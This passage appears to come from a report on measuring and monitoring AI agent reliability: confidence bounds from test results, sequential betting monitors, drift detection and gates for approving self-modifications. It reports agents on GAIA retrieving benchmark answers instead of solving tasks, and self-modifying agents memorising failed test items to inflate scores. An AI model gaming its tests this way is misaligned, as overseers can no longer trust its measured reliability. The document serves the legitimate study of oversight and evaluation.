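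Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes these results. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding may not hold for the stronger models released since.

The lag is also partly due to how the score works. On the tracker, all 15 agents score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. Predictability, by contrast, ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 and tends to be higher for more accurate agents. An agent can get full marks for outcome consistency by failing every time. One with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 on it, nearly the same as the 0.81 scored by an agent with 79.1% accuracy. These metrics help show how an agent behaves, but a buyer cannot convert the overall score into a probability that the next demand will succeed.

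The tracker also documents a problem that affects any test, which is that agents can find the answers instead of working them out. The researchers found three ways this could happen on GAIA. An input file contained the answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents looked up copies of the answers online. The researchers have since closed these routes. An agent that scores well by finding the answers will do worse in service, where it can't look them up, and no statistical analysis of the score can detect this.

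### Small changes to the task

People rarely phrase the same request in the same words. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and put them to 21 models. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the GSM8K questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. It also answered at least one rewording correctly for 64% of the questions it had originally got wrong. The original wording was not consistently easier or harder, so wording affects the average score less than it affects the result on any single question.

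*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines rewording of this kind with repeated tries. Its 544 elementary questions come in families of four close variants. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. This is more hopeful than the picture from GAIA, though these questions involve no tools and only a single exchange.

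Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots. It is useful for comparing models, but neither figure reliably predicts how often a model will fail an ordinary user.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) present a formal hypothesis test for consistency. They assume that an agent is perfectly consistent, compare its results on pairs of equivalent tasks, and reject the assumption if the results agree too rarely. In their experiments with two agents on three benchmarks, results agreed about 75% to 90% of the time when only the wording of the task changed. Changes to the agent's surroundings hurt results more. For example, when tools used XML instead of JSON as their data format, the accuracy of an agent based on the model Kimi-K2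 fell to 0.1% because the model wrote XML that programs could not read.

A test that assumes an agent is consistent can show that it isn't, but failing to reject that assumption doesn't prove consistency, because there may be too few data. The test also adds little when results are pass-or-fail, since one disagreement is enough to disprove perfect consistency. To support a guarantee, a test must instead assume that the agent fails too often until the data rule that out.

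### From test results to a bound

Suppose the agency wants to say that its agent fails on fewer than 1% of claims. It draws n claims at random from real use, and experts check every decision. If the true failure rate is p and the claims are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that fails on 1% of claims has a 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, chance of handling 299 claims without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. (With 298 claims, the chance at a 1% failure rate is just over 5%.) If the agency sees no failures in 299 claims, it can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For any other failure rate p, the number of failure-free claims needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is close to 3/p when p is small. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free claims, and showing that it is below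 0.01% takes 29,956.

As with any confidence bound, the 95% describes the procedure. An agency that follows the rule will pass an inadequate agent at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Good agents often fail the zero-failure test. An agent that fails on 0.5% of claims, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 299 claims without a failure. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. To be reasonably sure of passing, a supplier needs either an agent far more reliable than claimed or a longer test that allows some failures.

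The exact binomial bound covers that case. After x failures in n demands, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would have a probability below 5%. When x is zero, the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound.

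The deciding model failed on ten of 200 test claims, which gives an upper bound of 8.3% on its failure rate. The test therefore supports a reliability of at least 91.7%, not 95%. To support a failure rate below 1%, the agency needs to test 473 claims if the model fails on one of them and 628 if it fails on two. Small benchmarks provide weaker evidence. An agent that succeeded at all 26 of the τ-bench tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would have shown only that it fails less than 10.9% of the time, even if those tasks were a random sample of its work.

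The agency must choose the number of claims before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473, hoping to see no more. Either stopping point is valid on its own, but allowing both gives an agent with a 1% failure rate a 7.6% chance of passing, so the confidence is no longer 95%. Anytime-valid bounds allow the agency to check results continuously, but they require more data. Repairing the agent after a failure and continuing the count is worse, because the earlier successes belong to a different version.

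### Weighting the results by real use

These bounds assume that the test cases are drawn from the operational profile. Test sets rarely meet this assumption. Developers often add extra hard cases because easy ones reveal little.

A tester who records each case's category can still estimate reliability in real use. Suppose the deciding model gets 98 of 100 routine claims and 83 of 100 disputed claims right, for a raw score of 90.5%. If 80% of the agency's real claims are routine, weighting the two rates by that mix gives an estimated reliability of 95%.

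The upper bound on the failure rate also needs to be weighted by real use. A simple and cautious method is to calculate an exact bound for each category at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold at least 95% of the time. Two failures in 100 routine claims give an upper bound of 7.0%, and 17 in 100 disputed claims give 25.8%. Weighted by real use, these bounds put the overall failure rate at no more than 10.8%, which supports a claim of at least 89.2% reliability.

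Separate results by category also let the agency update its reliability claim without a new test. If disputed claims rise to half of the total, the same 200 results give a guaranteed minimum of 83.6%. This works only while the model's success rate within each category stays the same, and a change in the law could easily alter those rates.

Reweighting cannot make up for cases that the test left out. Suppose 3% of claims come from self-employed people, and the test contained none. The model might get all of these claims wrong, so the agency has to raise its bound on the failure rate from 10.8% to 13.5%. Only testing on self-employed claimants can lower it again. The same applies to categories that nobody thought to define, so a random sample of real claims remains valuable even when testing on it wastes effort on easy ones.

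Rabanser and colleagues object that an agent on the open web has no known operational profile. Separate bounds also partly answer this objection, because a provider that does not know its users' mix of demands can still publish a bound for each category, and each customer can weight the bounds by its own mix. The objection still holds for demands that fit no category, which may be a large share of those a general-purpose assistant receives.

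### Many runs of a few tasks

Succeeding once on each of 299 claims is much stronger evidence of reliability than succeeding 23 times on each of 13 claims, although both give 299 successes. Testers may be tempted to repeat claims because running an agent again is easier than finding a new task and working out its correct answer.

Suppose an agent misreads one rule and therefore always fails on the 5% of claims to which the rule applies. Its chance of handling 299 different claims without a failure is about one in five million. If it is instead tested on 13 claims, each run 23 times, that chance is 0.95¹³, or 51%, because an agent that succeeds at a claim once will also succeed in the other 22 runs. If all 299 of these runs succeed, they provide no more evidence than 13 failure-free demands, which support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 20.6%.

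Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. If a tester runs M randomly chosen tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + w/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces every term, but adding runs per task reduces only w/N. Even if the tester knew the exact success probability of each of the M tasks, they would still be uncertain about all other tasks.

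Devstral-2's scores on the same 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.1 points from one pass to the next. If the tasks were a random sample of the repairs the agent would face in use, one pass would estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging ten passes over the same tasks would reduce that error only to about 1.9 points. Those 5,000 runs therefore give about as much information about new tasks as a single run on each of 650 different tasks.

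Different tasks can also overlap. If 50 test claims all depend on the same rule, they resemble 50 runs of one claim more than 50 independent claims. Milletarì and Kundu caution that their formula assumes tasks are drawn independently from a common population, and that related or hand-picked tasks may need a different model.

Repeated runs of the same case can show how reliable the agent is on that case. If the agency needs to know whether the agent approves payments to one particular sanctioned account, 299 runs of that case without a failure support a failure rate below 1% on it. Repeated runs also show whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks. It would be sensible for the agency to use most of its runs on new claims and repeat a small share of them, enough to see whether the agent's mistakes are systematic.

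### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The amount of failure-free testing needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate claimed, which makes testing impractical for the strictest targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target for catastrophic failures, which is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

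*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) sets out the classic argument about what a rational assessor should believe after seeing a system run without failure. An assessor with no strong prior opinion should give only about an even chance that the system will run for as long again without failing. The same reasoning applies when testing is measured in demands instead of time. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n successes the probability that the next n also succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. A clean record over 299 claims is therefore fairly good evidence about the next ten claims but almost no evidence about the next million.

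An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion from the same test only by starting with a stronger belief. Someone already nearly sure that a system fails less than once in a billion hours will still think so after a thousand hours without failure, but the test adds very little support. Littlewood and Strigini examined other evidence that might justify such confidence, including the record of earlier products, the rate at which debugging removes faults, the use of several independently written versions, and formal proof. They concluded that none of it could support claims of such low failure rates for software of any real complexity. Later research has improved some of these methods, especially proof, but supporting a given claim by testing alone still takes just as long.

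Thousands of copies of an AI agent can work through test cases at once, which is an advantage over testing aircraft. Deciding whether each result is correct is harder. If a caseworker needs half an hour to judge a claim, 299 claims take about 150 hours, and the 29,956 needed to support a claimed failure rate of 0.01% take about 15,000 hours.

An automatic grader avoids that cost but makes errors of its own. Suppose it wrongly marks one correct decision in a thousand as a failure. A perfect agent would then appear to fail about 30 times in 29,956 claims, and someone would have to recheck each one. Missed failures are more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. If the grader is an LLM that misreads a rule the same way the agent does, the test won't record the resulting failures, however long it runs. In practice, the grader's error rate therefore limits how low a failure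 rate the test can support.

Frequent updates also limit how much reliability testing can demonstrate. Each new version needs its own evidence until someone shows that the old results still apply. Abraham and Bucknall documented about one release of "deepseek-chat" every two months. At that pace, an agency that decides 100 claims a day would decide about 5,800 between releases. Even if experts checked every decision and found no mistakes, the agency could not show a failure rate below about 0.05% before the next version arrived.

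## Monitoring a system that changes while in use

An agent can change faster than anyone can retest it, so the agency also needs evidence from the agent's actual work. Suppose caseworkers re-decide ten randomly chosen claims every working day, about 200 a month, and the agency wants an alarm if the deciding model's error rate rises above 5%.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level is designed for a single planned check of the data. If the agency tested each day's claims separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

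Pooling all the claims checked so far only delays the problem. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report that continuously checking online experiments that compare two versions of a web page can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations. Someone who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant will eventually get such a result, even if there is no real effect.

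The agency could instead divide its 5% allowance among the checks. A standard method gives the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i², so that the shares never total more than 5%, however long monitoring lasts. The tenth check then gets only 0.03%, so it takes very strong evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that such corrections lose much of the power to detect a problem because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

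### Betting against the hypothesis that all is well

A better method treats the test as a series of bets. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, in this case that the error rate is at most 5%. Before each claim is checked, the gambler stakes all their money on a ticket whose payout depends on the result. If the hypothesis is true, the expected payout is no more than the stake, so growing wealth is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

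Suppose the gambler suspects that the error rate has risen to 20%. The ticket multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4 if the decision was wrong and by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842 if it was right. At an error rate of 5%, the expected payout is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, and at lower error rates it is less. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the suspected rate divided by its probability under the hypothesis. These multipliers make wealth grow fastest in the long run if the suspicion is correct.

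| Checked claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Wealth afterwards | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.84 | 2.39 | 9.55 | 8.05 | 6.78 | 27.10 |

For a false-alarm probability α of 5%, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20. Here that happens at the eighth claim.

The rule works because, by Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. Suppose α is 0.05 and the gambler stops on reaching 20. Under the hypothesis, every bet is at best fair, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would push the expected value above 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the probability must be at most 5%. The argument holds for any number of claims, so the agency can check after every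 one.

Evidence already gathered also still counts if wealth later falls. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) treats one divided by the highest wealth so far as a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising data would be if the hypothesis were true. In the example, this p-value stays at or below 3.7% whatever happens after the eighth claim.

The choice of bet determines which changes the test can detect. If the error rate is 20%, this bet needs about 25 checked claims on average to raise the alarm. But if the rate has only doubled to 10%, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink, and the alarm may never sound. A bet designed for a 10% rate would detect that change after about 160 claims on average, or 16 working days. The gambler can also put half the money on each bet. Either bet then raises the alarm on its own if it multiplies its stake by 40.

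Frequent checking can even reduce the amount of data needed. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) compares two ways of deciding whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 flips for error probabilities of 5% in each direction. A test that stops when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 or falls to 0.05 has similar error rates and needs about 139 flips on average.

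### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence gives a new confidence bound after each observation. In at least a chosen share of repeated experiments, all the bounds are correct. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) derives such sequences from bets. A gambler bets against every possible error rate at once, and the sequence keeps the rates for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/α. After the eight claims above, it would exclude all error rates of 5% or less.

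A silent alarm does not show that the system is reliable, because the bet may have been too weak. To support a claim that the whole agent fails on fewer than 1% of claims, the gambler must bet against the hypothesis that it fails on 1% or more. Suppose the gambler expects a failure rate of 0.2%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Wealth reaches 20 after 373 claims without a failure, or after 574 claims with one. Tests of a fixed length need 299 and 473 claims for the same conclusions. The agency therefore needs 21% to 25% more data, but it can check at any time and extend the test after a failure. (Similar tests can govern the approval of a proposed update or certify a composed agent.)

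This conclusion is weaker for an adaptive agent. The gambler has refuted only the hypothesis that the failure rate was at least 1% on every claim, so the rate could have been low at first and be high now. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another kind of confidence sequence, which bounds the average rate so far even if the rate keeps changing.

### Comparing performance in use with the original test

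The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed compares two bounds. Before release, the agency calculates an upper bound U on the error rate from its test data, using a method that fails with probability at most δ₁. During use, it keeps recalculating a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since release. The probability that this second bound is ever too high is at most δ₂. The alarm sounds when

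Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the agency is willing to tolerate. If the average error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than ε, a false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to fail. Its probability is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitor runs.

A small initial test makes this monitor insensitive. The deciding model made ten errors on 200 claims, which gave an upper bound of 8.3% on its error rate. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm should not sound until the average error rate exceeds 10.3%. If the true rate was 5% at release, it could double without triggering the alarm. With 100 errors on 2,000 claims, the upper bound would be about 5.9% and the threshold 7.9%.

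The monitor is designed to ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although to a person it looks the least harmful. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised alarms for the other distortions too.

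The false-alarm guarantee requires independent observations and errors of limited size, but the data can drift in any way. Detection is slower because the monitor averages over the whole period since release. Suppose the deciding model errs on 5% of the first 1,000 checked claims and on 15% after that. Even if the agency knew both rates exactly, the average would take another 1,128 checked claims to pass 10.3%. At ten a day, that is more than five months.

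One remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee becomes a minimum average time before the first one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that minimum is 1/δ observations. At δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 checked claims, or two days. The agency would need δ = 0.1% to guarantee an average of 1,000 claims, and each test would then need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a related method has a shorter expected delay in detecting larger increases in average error.

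### When the model keeps changing

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitor to models that update their own weights during use. These models learn from new inputs without being given the right answers, for instance by adjusting their weights to make their predictions more confident. This can help them handle unfamiliar data, but it can also damage them so badly that some give the same answer to every input.

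The extended monitor averages the error rates of the successive versions, each measured on the data that version handled. It compares a lower bound on that average with the upper bound for the original model, using the same alarm rule. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the lower bound does not assume a constant error rate.

This approach works for the claims agent even though its memory grows while its weights stay fixed. Each day's agent counts as a new version. Because the agency chooses the day's ten claims at random, they are a fair sample of that version's work, whatever its memory contains. The agency still cannot tell from the average which version caused an error.

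### Missing and late answers

The monitor needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these are expensive. Schirmer and colleagues therefore developed a version that uses the model's uncertainty instead. On labelled data from before release, the monitor selects a cut-off above which it flags an output as doubtful. For results that are simply right or wrong, it estimates a minimum error rate as

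share flagged in use − share flagged but correct in the original data.

Suppose the deciding model was correct but uncertain on 2% of claims before release, and the monitor now flags 15%. The estimated minimum error rate is the difference, 13%. The full monitor also allows for sampling error and resets the cut-off as the model changes.

This estimate assumes that the share of outputs that are flagged but correct does not exceed its original level plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. The assumption could fail if a redesigned form lowered the model's confidence in claims it still decided correctly. If 10% of claims were flagged but correct, 5% flagged and wrong, and 1% wrong but not flagged, the true error rate would be 6%, but the monitor would report at least 13%.

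Confident errors cause the opposite problem. If the claims agent misreads a rule and finds its own earlier refusals as precedents, it may be fully confident in the wrong answer. The assumption then holds, but the alarm does not go off. Rabanser and colleagues' results on agents' confidence suggest that this version of the monitor would miss many of an agent's errors.

It worked much better on image classifiers. Schirmer and colleagues tested several adaptation methods on ordinary photographs, photographs with added noise, school portraits and satellite images. With severe noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It stayed silent on the unchanged photographs and on the satellite images, where error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer for every image. The assumption mostly held for adapting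 models after a short initial period, but it failed throughout for a non-adapting model under severe noise. Checking whether the assumption holds requires labels, which the method is meant to do without.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by using a few correct answers to adjust many automatic judgements. Suppose an LLM judge marks 9% of 1,500 decisions as wrong. Of another 100 decisions, the judge marks eight as wrong and caseworkers mark six. The judge's figure is two points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 7%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, provided both sets are random samples of the same work. If the judge is good, the estimate also varies less than one based only on the caseworkers' 100 checks.

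The new method made detection modestly faster. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the correct answers. Both had one correct answer per step, and the new method also had 15 automatic judgements. Better judges shortened the delay further, and with GPT-4.1 the average alarm came at step 450. In a test on images, the label-free monitor raised no alarm during the run.

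Correct answers may also arrive late. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for answers that come in delayed batches, and the delay postpones detection without adding false alarms. Random checks by caseworkers avoid two problems the agency would have if it relied on tribunal rulings instead. First, if a ruling takes six months and the agency decides 100 claims a day, it will decide about 12,500 claims before the first ruling arrives. Second, rulings are a biased sample, because people whose claims the agent wrongly granted have no reason to appeal.

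### When an adaptive system monitors its own errors

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Premise Is the Problem* that using the same feedback both to update a model and to monitor it can invalidate the monitor's guarantee. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as traffic levels or electricity use. A separate learning component corrected the forecasts as new values arrived. A monitor then bet against the hypothesis that the forecast errors were exchangeable.

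Each forecast covers 96 steps, and a model makes a new one at every step, so the outcomes for two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. One unusual value can raise the error score of 96 forecasts in a row. High scores follow high scores even if the process that generates the data never changes, and shuffling the scores would destroy this pattern. A gambler can exploit the pattern by betting that the next score will resemble the last, so the bets are no longer fair under normal conditions and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

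Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with no real change and a scoring rule fixed at its true value. When each forecast had fresh outcomes, wealth reached 20 in two or three of 60 runs, in line with the 5% limit. When the outcomes overlapped, wealth reached 20 in 58 or 59 runs. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for this fixed rule, but the guarantee has not been proved for a component that learns.

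On real data, the monitor raised alarms even when the forecasting models' weights were frozen. The models' errors triggered it in all 45 runs, and in 39 of 45 when the researchers measured each error relative to recent variation. Overlap is one reason, and patterns that persist over time in the data are another. Real traffic and weather do change, so these alarms are weaker evidence of a faulty monitor than the simulation is. They do show that freezing a model's weights is not enough to make its errors exchangeable.

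Learning can itself cause false alarms. In another simulation, the learning component was still refining its estimate of the normal amount of noise, and the monitor treated the change in that estimate as a change in the data. It raised a false alarm in every run, compared with one to three of 60 runs when the estimate was held fixed.

The agency would make a similar mistake if it fed its monitor a daily score based on the past 30 days of checks, since consecutive scores would share 29 days. It should count each checked claim only once. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor would have the same problem, because overlapping scores also violate its independence assumption.

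Learning can also hide a change from a monitor. After a lasting shift in the data, the learning component adjusted within 96 steps, and a detector tracking its errors raised no alarm in any of 45 runs. The same detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it tracked the unmodified model's errors. The lack of alarms did not mean that the adaptation had solved the problem. When the learning component received feedback only as it would become available in practice, its forecasts were less accurate overall than the unmodified model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. Under the unrealistic assumption that it received all 96 outcomes immediately, it improved the forecasts in 12 of 15 cases.

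The agency could therefore run each checked claim through a frozen copy of the agent with an empty memory, which would add only ten decisions a day. If the copy made fewer errors than the agent, the agency would have reason to suspect that the memory was making the agent worse.

The response to an alarm also needs testing. In Han and colleagues' main experiments, an alarm made the learning component reset part of its state and adapt faster. With immediate feedback, errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, and removing the reset reduced this to one.

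### Adjusting predictions instead of raising an alarm

A monitor leaves the remedy to someone else. Adaptive conformal inference continually adjusts the system's caution instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeable data. Their method changes the size of its sets of possible answers according to recent mistakes:

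αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and αₜ is the setting used to build the set at step t. A lower αₜ produces a larger set. The error term errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The size of each adjustment depends on γ.

Suppose the claims agent predicts a set of possible award levels and sends the claim to a caseworker if the set contains more than one level. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05 points. After a change in the law, the sets miss the right award on 15 of the next 50 checked claims. The setting falls from 10% to 5%, so the sets grow and more claims go to caseworkers.

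Over T predictions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the initial setting. This holds for any sequence of data, with no assumption of exchangeability or independence. The proof adds up all the adjustments. If the setting falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss, which brings the setting back down. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and this limits how far the total number of misses can stray from its target.

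With the agency's numbers, the bound is 181/T. It guarantees only an average miss rate below 28.1% after 1,000 checked claims and below 11.8% after 10,000. At ten checks a day, 10,000 claims take about four years. Setting γ to 0.05 would guarantee a rate below 11.9% after 1,000 claims, but each miss would change the setting by 4.5 points, and the sets could swing between very large and very small.

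Performance can be much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted daily stock volatility, aiming for 90% of their prediction sets to be correct. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ordinary method's success rate for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, fell well below the target, while the adaptive method's stayed close to it. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also worked well on the other eight they examined.

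Even if a system's long-run average miss rate exactly meets the target, its miss rate at a particular time can be much higher. A system with a miss rate of 5% for eleven months and 65% in the twelfth averages 10% over the year, if the number of claims is the same each month. A useless system could also meet a 10% target by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

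An average can also hide differences between groups. If 80% of claims are routine and 20% are disputed, miss rates of 5% for routine claims and 30% for disputed ones average 10%. The agency could keep a separate setting for each group, but each bound would then depend on the number of checks in that group. After 10,000 checks in total, the bound for disputed claims would still allow a deviation of nine percentage points.

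Two later methods, both from 2025 and cited by Han and colleagues, address some of the difficulties with data collected over time. Sun and Yu's method is designed to maintain the success rate through abrupt changes, and Lee, Xu and Xie's is designed for data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Both improve the prediction sets, but neither fixes a monitor whose own scores violate its assumptions.

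## Approving updates without losing the guarantee

Monitoring detects a harmful change only after the agent has used it on real claims. An update gate is a test that every proposed change must pass before it goes into service. A gate can serve as the validation step in a predetermined change control plan. If an agent rewrites its own instructions every night, a gate can also test each rewrite before the agent uses it.

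Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate for systems that modify themselves. If someone proposed new instructions for the deciding model, the agency would follow these steps:

1. It freezes the proposed version, the current version and the scoring rule.
2. It sets the chance of wrongly accepting this update that it will tolerate, and records that figure before seeing any results.
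3. It runs both versions on the same held-out claims, which played no part in designing the update.
4. It installs the new version if the test shows an improvement, and otherwise keeps the old one.
5. It records the attempt even if the update failed, because failed attempts also use up the permitted error.

The agent must have no way to alter the test, the held-out claims or the record of attempts.

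The agency also needs a way to undo an accepted update that turns out badly. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for work on two safeguards for an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and code around the model. Canary deployment gives a new version to a small share of users first, and rollback restores the old version. Rollback is harder for the claims agent than for ordinary software because restoring last month's instructions leaves the bad version's refusals in memory, where the retriever can still find them as precedents. The agency has to restore the memory too, and reopen the affected claims. Both steps require a record of what each update changed. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that treating an update as a single unit hides which lasting changes matter for safety.

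### False acceptances add up

Repeated gate tests have the same problem as daily monitoring checks. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of useless updates and the tests are independent, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 50 useless updates. Many self-modifying agents use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises the score. If two versions of the deciding model are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the new one will score higher on a set of 200 claims about 45% of the time.

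*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect of this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions for school mathematics problems. Each revision was tested on the same 40 problems, and no large improvement was available. The models kept 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost nothing overall, so useless changes are not always harmful.

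ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting test that counts only the problems on which the two versions disagree. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these. A gambler who stakes half their money on the new version each time has 1.5 times as much after a win and half as much after a loss. The update passes when the gambler has 20 times the starting amount, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss. If the versions disagree on 4% of claims, finding eight disagreements takes about 200 claims. In the experiment above, this test accepted fewer than one change per run. It limits the probability of a false acceptance to 5% for each update, but not for the whole run.

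### What an error budget costs

To limit the risk over a series of updates, the agency can divide one error budget among the tests, as it could among daily checks. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the tests' individual error probabilities. This holds even if later updates depend on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it.

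Hoeffding's inequality shows how much data such tests can need. To ensure, with probability at least 1 − α, that the true failure rate is no more than ε above the measured rate, it is enough to label

n = ln(1/α) / (2ε²)

cases. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 15,000 cases.

If the number of updates is unlimited, the agency can again use shares proportional to 1/t². For a total of 5%, the t-th update gets 6 × 0.05/(π²t²).

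| Update | Share of the 5% budget | Labelled cases for a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 17,500 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 40,500 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 63,500 |

The number of labeled cases required grows slowly with each update, but it is high from the start. The tenth update would require about 40,000 claims, which caseworkers would need about 20,000 hours to label at half an hour per claim. An agency that decides 100 claims each working day would take more than a year and a half to receive that many claims.

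The agency can reduce these numbers if the failure rate is close to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most. A normal approximation for a rate near 5% gives about 1,300 cases for a single test at 95% confidence and 5,600 for the tenth update. An agency that commits to at most ten updates can also split the budget equally among them. Each test then needs 26,500 cases under Hoeffding's inequality, which is more than the table gives for the first update and less than it gives for the tenth.

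### Reusing the test claims

These calculations assume fresh test cases for every update. ZayxShawn points out that a self-modifying agent rarely has a steady supply of them, so developers tend to reuse one set.

Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 claims. Each version is right on 95% of real claims, and the versions make mistakes independently. The highest score among the 20 will be about 97.6% on average, although the version that gets it is no better than the others. The problem gets worse if the results influence the next version. An agent that sees which test claims it got wrong can store a note about each one. It will then score nearly 100% on the test claims without improving on any others.

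Statisticians have found ways to reuse a test set safely by limiting what it reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, built on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and introduced a reusable holdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can query the held-out data only through an algorithm. If a version scores about the same on both sets, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If the scores differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

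An even simpler approach is to reveal only whether each update passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) observes that a developer's possible choices then form a tree. If the agency plans ten updates, the first is fixed in advance, the second can take two forms depending on the first result, the third can take four, and so on, for a total of 1,023 possible updates. If the agency divides its 5% error budget equally among them, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 49,600 claims for a one-point margin, and all ten tests can use the same claims. Using a fresh set for each test would require about 265,000 claims in total. The paper's own procedures are designed to work with smaller samples.

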